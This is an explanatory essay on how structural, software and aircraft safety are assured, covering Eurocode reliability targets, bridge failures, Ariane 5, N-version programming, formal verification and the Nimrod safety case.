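For structures of ordinary importance, such as homes and offices, BSI gives a target β of 3.8 against collapse over 50 years, which corresponds to about 7 failures in 100,000. The target is 4.3 where a collapse would have very serious consequences and 3.3 where they would be slight. For lasting serviceability failures it is 1.5, or about 1 in 15. The 2020 draft of the second generation keeps the 3.8 target. The first generation remains the standard in Britain until 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Set of BS EN 1991-1-2:2002 National Annex*.

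Code writers mostly worked from the safety of existing structures, rather than from a decision about how many collapses society could accept. BSI states that calibration to a long experience of building tradition was the leading principle for most of the partial factors. NSAI's draft describes how to do this calibration with reliability calculations. The code writers take a set of structures that follow an existing code and calculate β for each. If they consider the safety of those structures satisfactory, they use the average β as the target, then adjust the new factors until new designs come as close to it as possible.

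Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, complained that the Eurocode doesn't make clear whether its target of 3.8 is based on economics or on human safety. In theory the target should also depend on how much extra safety costs, but it doesn't. He called this an unsolved problem for code writers. Calibration to past practice also doesn't answer how much risk people should accept in return for a bridge.

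There is still a good argument for calibrating this way, because existing practice has a good safety record. Calgaro and Gulvanessian's *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* reproduces an estimate that structural failure in Britain kills about 0.14 people per million each year, compared with 4 per million for building fires in Australia. Calibration also lets some errors cancel out, but only while the old and new structures behave in the same way. If the engineer's model makes every steel post look 10 per cent stronger than it is, it overstates the strength of old and new posts equally, so the comparison between them remains fair. Norled relied on a similar comparison when it set out to match the safety of a diesel ferry.

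Even for familiar structures, the factors meet the reliability target only roughly. Köhler and colleagues applied the existing factors to 810 design cases with different materials, ways of failing and mixtures of load. With the most cautious of three permitted formulas, β averaged 3.74, close to the target, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 1 failure in 120 to 1 in 300,000. Separate factors for each kind of load, including a rise from 1.5 to 2.35 for snow, would have roughly halved the scatter. Köhler and colleagues also knew of no evidence that the code had led to more failures in about 20 years of use. If many real buildings had a 1 in 120 chance of collapse, engineers would probably have noticed by now, so the calculations may leave out some of the strength that real structures have. In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, Formichi, Landi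 and Croce (2025) describe the discussion about targets and factors as ongoing.

### When a familiar form becomes a new one

Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes a study of 143 structural accidents that Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published in 1977. They identified a series of bridge failures in which engineers had followed the accepted method of the day and provided all the strength it required. Each bridge failed through a kind of behaviour that the method did not properly cover.

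| Year | Bridge | Form | What the accepted method missed or underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Trussed cast-iron girder | Beams buckling sideways and twisting |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of parts in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Movement caused by wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with small imperfections and stresses from welding |

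Sibly and Walker thought these failures followed a common pattern. In early bridges of a given form, some factor has little effect on strength or stability, so designers can safely neglect it. Later designers use the same method for longer or lighter bridges, until the neglected factor determines whether the bridge stands.

The Dee bridge shows how an argument from similarity can go wrong. Its span of almost 100 feet was the longest of its type. According to Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the government inspector who passed it in 1846 opposed this kind of design, but virtually admitted that he approved the bridge because so many others seemed to be working. It collapsed the following year. Engineers had thought the wrought-iron ties would provide reserve strength, but the ties put extra compression and bending into the beams.

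The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had lost knowledge that earlier designers had. Wind had destroyed suspension bridges since 1818, and by the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, understood that a deck had to be stiff. He and his contemporaries added trusses and extra stays. These worked so well that by the 1900s failure from wind-driven movement seemed unlikely, and designers gradually left out the stiffening to make decks more slender. Tacoma's deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York, and its length was 72 times its width, more than double the New York ratio. It collapsed in a 42-mile-an-hour wind. There had been warnings, since other recent suspension bridges had moved in the wind, one of them with potentially destructive oscillations. Engineers restored the stiffening trusses when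 they rebuilt the bridge.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and closed three days later because it swayed from side to side and the authorities thought the movement dangerous. People push sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps. Footbridge designers had not counted this force among the loads, and it had never mattered much on stiffer bridges. Petroski wrote in 2004 that once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the deck move more. The bridge reopened in February 2002, after engineers added dampers to absorb the motion.

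A year before, the Solferino footbridge in Paris had swayed on its opening day, even though its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal this kind of weakness. Crowds had also set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swinging sideways in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but footbridge engineers generally treated these highway bridges as anomalies.

At both Tacoma and London, the deck's movement changed the force acting on it. The simple formula for β treats load and strength as independent, so it no longer applied. An engineer could have doubled the strength of every cable, calculated an excellent β and still had a bridge that moved too much.

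The evidence for the 30-year interval is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion, and they had picked a handful of failures from 143 accidents. They suggested that 30 years is long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, so that people forget the limits of a design method but keep using it. The story of Roebling's trusses fits this well. But Petroski had used the interval to predict a dramatic failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, and none fell. He instead counted the swaying footbridges in London and Paris as fulfilling the prediction, which is hard to prove wrong if either a collapse or a wobble counts. According to Brady, he left out the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis because undersized joining plates had caused it, rather than a new kind of behaviour.

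A designer of a new form of bridge can at least list what older bridges depended on and check whether the new one still has it. BSI's code provides for tests, such as wind tunnel experiments, to reduce uncertainty about loads. NSAI's draft allows an engineer to calculate reliability directly when the partial factors don't cover a new material. Both methods are useful, but they can include only behaviour that someone has thought of.

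### Errors outside the calculation

Engineers also make ordinary mistakes. The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, fell during construction with 86 workers on it, and only 11 survived. Its chief consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, never visited the site. The main design engineer did, but he had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs. A royal commission found that the work had been disorganised and that those in charge had not taken the size of the structure seriously enough.

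The formula for β does not account for human errors, such as the absence of a chief engineer. BSI warns that the real frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which partial factor design does not consider. Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who helped to draft the code, attribute actual failure rates mainly to human error. They describe the calculated probabilities as notional values for comparing structures and calibrating codes.

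The formula describes how strength varies among posts made to the same drawing, so breaking more correctly made posts doesn't show how often one will be made to the wrong drawing. Dependable figures for such mistakes are also hard to get. Vrouwenvelder reported that methods for estimating human error were developing, but were still far from being usefully combined with structural reliability analysis.

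Suppose, as an invented example, that a mistake leaves 1 post in 1,000 with half its intended strength. Its average strength is then 300 kN, the same as the average load, so it has about an even chance of failing. These posts add 50 failures per 100,000 to the 8 that the original calculation gave. An inspector who caught nine out of ten of the mistakes would cut the total from 58 to 13. Calculating the original 8 more precisely could not bring a similar reduction. In his book on bridge failures, which The Happy Pontist reviewed in *Failed Bridges* (2010), Joachim Scheer found hardly any case that more detailed calculation would have prevented. More often, the cause was something nobody had considered, or someone had been grossly rash.

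Structural engineers therefore deal with error by other means. The Eurocode assumes that qualified people design and build the structure, that somebody supervises them, and that the owner maintains it and uses it as the designer intended. For the most important structures, BSI suggests inspection by a third party. Calgaro and Gulvanessian believed that bridges are generally more reliable than buildings because they are supervised more closely. Engineers also try to make structures robust, so that local damage does not bring down the rest. Robustness helps even when nobody foresaw the cause of the damage. If a footbridge can stand on three of its four posts, it may survive a lorry hitting one, a bad weld or a mistake in the drawings. Robustness offers less protection if the same mistake is in all four posts.

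### Safety cases for occupied towers

The code's assumptions about maintenance and use have to hold for decades after the designer has left. The 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in west London spread up the outside through cladding that contractors had added during a refurbishment. Parliament then passed the *Building Safety Act 2022*, which requires a safety case report for occupied high-rise residential buildings in England. The main duty to prepare one, in section 85, came fully into force on 17 January 2024, according to Gowling WLG's *New sections of the Building Safety Act in force*.

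The government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, applies to buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes. It covers two dangers, structural failure and the spread of fire or smoke. A "principal accountable person", usually the owner or manager responsible for the structure and exterior, has to write the report. A companion guide, *Safety case for a high-rise residential building*, distinguishes the report from the safety case itself, which includes the underlying information that those responsible must keep up to date in digital form.

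Much of the report covers things that engineers take for granted in a design calculation. The owner has to describe the building's materials, its structural problems, any refurbishment and any change of use, and explain how to prevent overloading. The report must also explain how staff inspect fire doors, how contractors' work could breach the barriers that slow a fire, and what residents should do in an emergency. The owner should update the report when work affects these risks.

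An owner can examine the building itself, which the original designer could not do. Vrouwenvelder explains how engineers can revise a calculated probability of failure after an inspection. A crack may raise that probability for two reasons, since it weakens the structure and may also be a sign that the loads are heavier than the designer expected.

The duty is looser than the one that followed Piper Alpha. An offshore operator could not run a platform without an accepted safety case, whereas people already live in most of these towers. The owner must prepare the report as soon as possible but need send it to the Building Safety Regulator only on request, or when the regulator calls the building in for assessment. Section 85 requires an assessment of the risks and "a brief description of any steps taken" to manage them. An owner could supply both without much of an argument connecting them,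 a gap Kelly also found in older safety cases. Under the guidance, the report should explain how each accountable person is taking "all reasonable steps", which narrows the gap. The regulator adds in *Help to prepare safety case reports* that this need not mean extensive or expensive work.

Basic facts about an old tower may be missing. The guidance singles out blocks built from large prefabricated panels, the system used at Ronan Point, a London tower that partly collapsed in 1968. Their owners must state whether anyone has strengthened the building since then. If someone has but no records survive, the owner must explain how they established the structure's current condition.

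## Why can software not be given a safety margin like a bridge?

An engineer who has no drawings of an old tower can drill out a cylinder of its concrete and crush it to measure its strength. The owner of a program often has something better than drawings, since the code sets out exactly what the computer will do and every copy is identical. But there is no comparable test that measures how far a piece of code is from failing.

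*A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design* (Spector and Gifford, 1986) includes an interview with Gerard Fox, who had designed bridges for 38 years. Fox said his firm's models came within 10 to 20 per cent of the real structures. Engineers generally used a safety factor of 1.8 to cover mistakes in the model as well as variation in loads and materials. With that factor, if the force on a post is 20 per cent higher than the model predicted, the post is still 50 per cent stronger than it needs to be.

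### Where the comparison breaks down

The safety factor works because structures are mostly continuous, so a small change in load has a small effect. A post that carries 281 kilonewtons instead of 280 shortens slightly more. An engineer who loads it to 500 without damage has also learned about the loads in between. The National Academies cite this continuity as the reason limited testing can give compelling evidence about a physical object.

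A program can handle the number 32,767 correctly and fail at 32,768 because the larger number doesn't fit in the space the programmer set aside for it. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Without such a stress, engineers have nothing to multiply by a safety factor such as 1.8. Programs do have a few limits that resemble stresses, such as memory and processing time, and engineers can leave some of each spare. But Littlewood and Strigini found no clear understanding of how load affects a computer's behaviour, so they considered "stress testing" more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

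A small change in conditions can sometimes make a bridge fail suddenly, as the Tacoma Narrows collapse showed. Fox said that failures usually happen when engineers extrapolate beyond their experience and models. A program, however, can fail suddenly even on an input in the middle of its normal range.

Bridge designers also know how their materials behave. The American highway bridge specification gives allowable stresses for steel and concrete, based on tests of many samples. A program's basic instructions behave even more predictably than steel, but the programmer may have combined the wrong ones. Other programs by the same team are poor samples for judging a new one. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a system that controls an aircraft electronically, and pointed out that nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity.

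Code does not wear out as steel does when it cracks and corrodes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explained that software faults are there from the beginning. Failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. An inspector can find a fatigue crack while it is still growing, but a software fault gives no such warning. An identical spare copy contains the same fault. Littlewood and Strigini considered complexity the real source of design faults, so by their reasoning, replacing the software with similarly complex electronics wouldn't help.

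Code is also much easier to change. When the builders of the Penang Bridge in Malaysia proposed using steel bars instead of wire cables, its designers had to reanalyse parts of the bridge because the change affected its stiffness. A programmer can make an equally important change in an afternoon without anyone repeating the analysis. The owner can fix a fault in thousands of copies overnight, but a bad fix can introduce a worse fault. People are also tempted to keep adding features, which makes the program more complex.

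Some of the difference may be because software engineering is a younger profession than bridge engineering. Spector and Gifford noted that bridge engineers checked each other's work more formally than many software groups did. Parnas, in *Software Engineering—Missing in Action*, complained that researchers and practitioners had failed to create a new engineering discipline for software. Better engineering practice would prevent many faults, but it would not make programs continuous, so a small change could still have a large effect.

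### How long would testing take?

An assessor who can't measure a program's strength can instead run it and see how often it fails. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that the program runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Butler and Finelli showed that this constant rate is a good approximation when each input has the same very small chance of causing a failure.

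A developer wants to show that the rate is below some value r. A program that fails at exactly that rate would survive the test with probability e^(−rT), and a worse program would be less likely to survive. For confidence C, the developer needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C. The shortest test that achieves this lasts

T = ln(1 ÷ (1 − C)) ÷ r hours, without a single failure.

For 99 per cent confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(100), or about 4.6. The results for different rates are:

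| Failure rate to rule out | Test with one copy | Test with 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 53 years | 19 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 5,300 years | 5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Penny and colleagues stopped finding tests convincing at roughly the level in the second row. For catastrophic failures of airliner systems, regulators commonly require the level in the last row, which takes 4.6 billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider that requirement extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The same formula limits what test driving can show about driverless cars.

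Bridge engineers can't confirm that they meet their usual target for collapse by observing failures, because the target is equivalent to less than one failure in 5 billion hours. Instead, they calculate a reliability index, which lets them use a few dozen strength tests to support a claim about very rare events. This index can't be calculated for software, which has no measured strength.

Fixing faults during testing helps less as the test goes on. The faults that show up often are found first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of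 running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, after software has run for T hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of surviving another t hours at T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

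The problem is much smaller for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli imagined a computer that receives one input a month in service but can be tested on ten a second. About 16 days of testing would establish the same level of reliability as more than a million years of testing would for a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second in service. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is therefore a better candidate for statistical testing than an autopilot. The test inputs still have to resemble the real ones, because a program that is reliable in one setting may not be reliable in another.

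### A safety margin that belonged to another rocket

Software that has worked for years in one system can still fail in another. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, had navigation units that ran almost the same software as those on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after takeoff, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The navigation unit's computer detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit, running identical software, had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message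 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The calculation had no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it kept running for a while so that staff could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

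The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three alone because they believed the values were physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". They were also trying to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and protecting every variable would have added to it. Leaving one conversion unprotected therefore helped preserve a margin in processing time, but it relied on a safety margin that existed only on Ariane 4's flight path.

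The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it either. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. In safety case terms, Ariane 4's record was good evidence for Ariane 4's operating environment, which differed from Ariane 5's. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits, which someone could have compared with the new rocket's flight path.

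A second unit of the same design was a sensible precaution against a broken chip, but it did not protect against a common-cause failure from a fault in the software both units shared. The board thought the project had concentrated too much on random hardware failures. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct, rather than assuming it is correct until shown to be faulty, as the project had done.

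### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers can try to address the shared fault by having several teams write the same program without talking to each other, then running all the versions at once and using the majority's answer. They call this N-version programming. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about 3 executions in a trillion.

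In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote, separately, a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

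Two or more of the programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. This is true if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them all.

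Programs can fail on the same input even when their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 100 million. In fact they both fail on one in 100,000, 1,000 times as often.

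Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The use of students is a fair concern, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with others. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem, so the size of the effect may differ in other software.

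AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake. When they had to find the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the model, the company or the programming language didn't reliably remove the shared failures.

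Voting still reduced failures. The average number fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. One very bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. A group still failed when two of its three programs made the same mistake. Ron and colleagues considered the results strong evidence for the method. They are strong evidence that voting protects against one poor program, but they don't justify multiplying the failure rates together.

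Testing a particular set of programs for independence doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an assessor who concluded from this that the programs were independent would underestimate their joint failure rate by hundreds of times or more. Proving the joint rate low enough takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

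Separate programs are more useful when the system can switch to a safe state if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could land without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Ariane 5 had no comparable safe state 37 seconds into its flight. The A310 and railway systems did not need to determine which program was right, but they could still miss an error that both programs shared.

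### Confidence from how the software was made

Regulators also look at how developers write and check the software. The general international standard for safety systems with programmable electronics is IEC 61508. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes the standard's approach as measuring risk and reducing it until it is acceptable, which was new when the standard appeared in the late 1990s. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, with stricter requirements for more critical functions. DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, has five levels. Where a failure could crash the aircraft, developers must test more, and more of the checking must be independent of the people who wrote the code.

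This grading is a sensible way to allocate effort, and like a bridge code, it records what has worked. But a bridge code's factors come from measured strengths and loads, whereas nobody has measured how much each review or test reduces a program's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all of n earlier projects. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure next time. Even this estimate is optimistic, because "success" here means achieving an extremely low failure rate, and nobody could have tested ten projects for long enough to confirm that they had achieved it.

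A safety case can combine this kind of evidence with testing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that an assessor can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about a reliability claim. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses whatever partial confidence they can justify and assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose that reviews and analysis make an assessor 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and that it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. If there is a fault after all, how often does it show itself? A fault that appeared every 100 hours would almost certainly have shown up in the test. One that appeared every 10 million hours is unlikely to matter during the next ten. The worst case is a fault that appears about once in 10,000 hours. It has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout the test and a 1 in 1,000 chance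 of appearing in the next ten hours. The chance of a failure in those ten hours is therefore at most about

(0.1 × 0.37 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.00004,

or 1 in 25,000. An observer with no prior opinion would have put it at 1 in 1,000.

That is a large gain from a modest belief, and it would be enough for many systems, but it is still about 4,000 times worse than one failure in a billion hours. To reach that level with the same test, the assessor would have to be about 99.997 per cent sure beforehand that the program had no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that a test of practical length can support a claim of extreme reliability only if the assessor almost believed the claim already. They thought such beliefs needed a scientific basis, which the usual claims for software development methods lacked.

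### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof could give stronger grounds for confidence than testing. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do and prove that the code meets it for every possible input, usually with a computer checking each step. The proof covers both 32,767 and 32,768, whereas a test of one wouldn't show that the program works for the other, because software can behave very differently on neighboring inputs.

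In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. By 2009 a team in Australia had proved that the code of seL4, the small central part of an operating system, matched its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is within the 10 to 30 person-years that Fox had estimated for designing a large bridge.

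AI can reduce the work of proving software correct by writing the proofs, and developers don't have to trust the AI because a separate program can check them. People still have to decide what to prove. A proof shows that the code matches its specification, given certain assumptions about the computer and its surroundings. The specification for Ariane 5 required the navigation computer to shut down after an error and left out the rocket's new flight path, so engineers could have proved that the code met the specification and still lost the rocket.

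Writing a good specification is therefore a large part of the work. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey proposed documents that let reviewers systematically compare a program's behaviour with the engineering requirements for the whole system. Canada's nuclear regulator used many of their ideas. Comparing the two gives engineers who know the plant a chance to notice missing requirements, which a proof checker can't detect.

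Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, provided that the world model is correct.

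Andrew Dickson objected, also in 2024, that a proof is about symbols and not about the physical world. To prove that an AI system could never help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, researchers would need a very detailed model of human biology and accurate measurements of the conditions to which they applied it. Dickson did not expect either to be available soon enough for strong guarantees against the threats that people worry about most. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer this objection, because researchers would still lack the necessary knowledge of the world.

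The objection has less force when a simple, cautious model of the world is enough. If a computer controls a train's brakes, for example, engineers can assume that the train needs 30 per cent more distance to stop than it did in trials, and then prove that the program always starts braking early enough. They don't need to predict the exact state of the rails. The safety margin is in the braking distance rather than the code, which is possible because braking distance is a physical quantity that engineers can measure and that changes gradually with speed and the state of the rails. It is much harder to find such a quantity for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

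## How is a safety case tested, and does it make systems safer?

People have to check most of a safety case, because it is ordinary reasoning about the physical world and not a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. Three organisations worked on the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, but none of them dealt with the hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006.

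### What the Nimrod safety case said

A duct carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through a bay in the lower fuselage of Nimrod XV230. Fuel got into the bay, the duct ignited it, and the crew had no way to reach the fire. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed while the aircraft was refuelling in the air. The British military's guidance on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, points out that on this account nothing on the aircraft had broken. A valve let out excess fuel as designed, and the duct in the bay behind it was at its intended temperature.

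The safety case, finished the year before, should have caught this combination. According to the guidance, it instead made several false statements about the bay:

| Safety case | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the bay. | The bay had no such system. |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started. | Crews used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. |
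| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006. |

Anyone who serviced the aircraft could have corrected the last of these. If the figure was a rate per aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. But Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a site owned by the manufacturer, BAE Systems, gave full access to it.

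The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the safety case passed. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then rated H73 as tolerable.

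Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they were writing down what they already knew. That record was less relevant than they thought, because the manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the aircraft had flown with it for only about half of those years. The RAF had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s, and a duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

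Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the military to rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. Involving those people would probably have helped most, since a mechanic could have spotted the errors in an hour. Writing the case in-house would not have been enough, because the ministry's own team rated H73 as tolerable.

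### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on separately written programs, began studying safety cases after advising the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She criticised them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and summarised her criticism in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014). Her main objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and a reviewer who reads the argument is prone to the same bias. She thought regulators would do better to enforce prescriptive rules based on past accidents.

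The Nimrod case fits this description closely, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

Prescriptive rules may not prevent confirmation bias either. Leveson argued that they do, because an engineer who has to follow a set process doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. In the same discussion, Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation, an industry she admired, did not suffer badly from confirmation bias too. A set process does stop an engineer from skipping an inconvenient test, but someone still has to decide what counts as a hazard and how serious it is. A person who believes the aircraft is safe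 can fill in a mandatory hazard form as carelessly as the Nimrod teams did.

Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a real problem, and reply that someone should challenge the argument while it is being written. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, considered the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, but rejected criticisms that assume engineers write the case only at the end of a project. If a reviewer finds a flaw in the argument while the design is still on paper, the engineers can change the design, for example by moving a duct. If the aircraft is already flying, they are under pressure to write what Kelly called an "apologetic" safety case, which explains why the system doesn't quite work as intended but is still acceptable. Kelly also noticed that teams often had someone who could build an argument but nobody with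 the skill to challenge it.

### How reviewers attack an argument

A defeater, such as the doubt about the size of the ferry's gas leak, can apply to a claim, to the evidence or to the step between them. Suppose that the Nimrod case had claimed that a fire in the bay was improbable, and had offered the low rate of coupling leaks as evidence. A reviewer could have raised three defeaters, each beginning with "unless":

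- The claim is true, unless the duct can burst, as one did in 2004.
- The evidence is sound, unless the mechanics' records show far more leaks.
- The evidence supports the claim, unless fuel can get into the bay without leaking from a coupling.

The third was probably fatal to XV230. A reviewer could easily have missed it by spending months improving the estimate of coupling leaks without asking about other sources of fuel. Yet RAF crews already knew that the valve could expel fuel during refuelling, and that the fuel could run back along the fuselage and get inside.

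Eliminative argumentation, a method developed at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, builds the whole safety case out of reasons for doubt, called defeaters. The team lists the reasons why each claim might be false and tries to eliminate them one by one. Confidence grows as defeaters are eliminated, whereas in an ordinary case it tends to grow as supporting evidence accumulates. A reply to a defeater can have defeaters of its own. For example, if the author answers a doubt about leaks by saying that the recorded leaks were all in other parts of the aircraft, the reviewer can ask who checked. A team that has eliminated nine of its ten defeaters cannot claim a 90 per cent probability of safety, because the tenth may be the one that matters and nobody knows how many are missing from the list.

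Reviewers have limited time, so they have to choose which parts of a safety case to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers set those requirements. In the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This suggests that reviewers usually gain more from an extra hour on the list of hazards than on the test results, at least in an industry that already tests as thoroughly as aviation.

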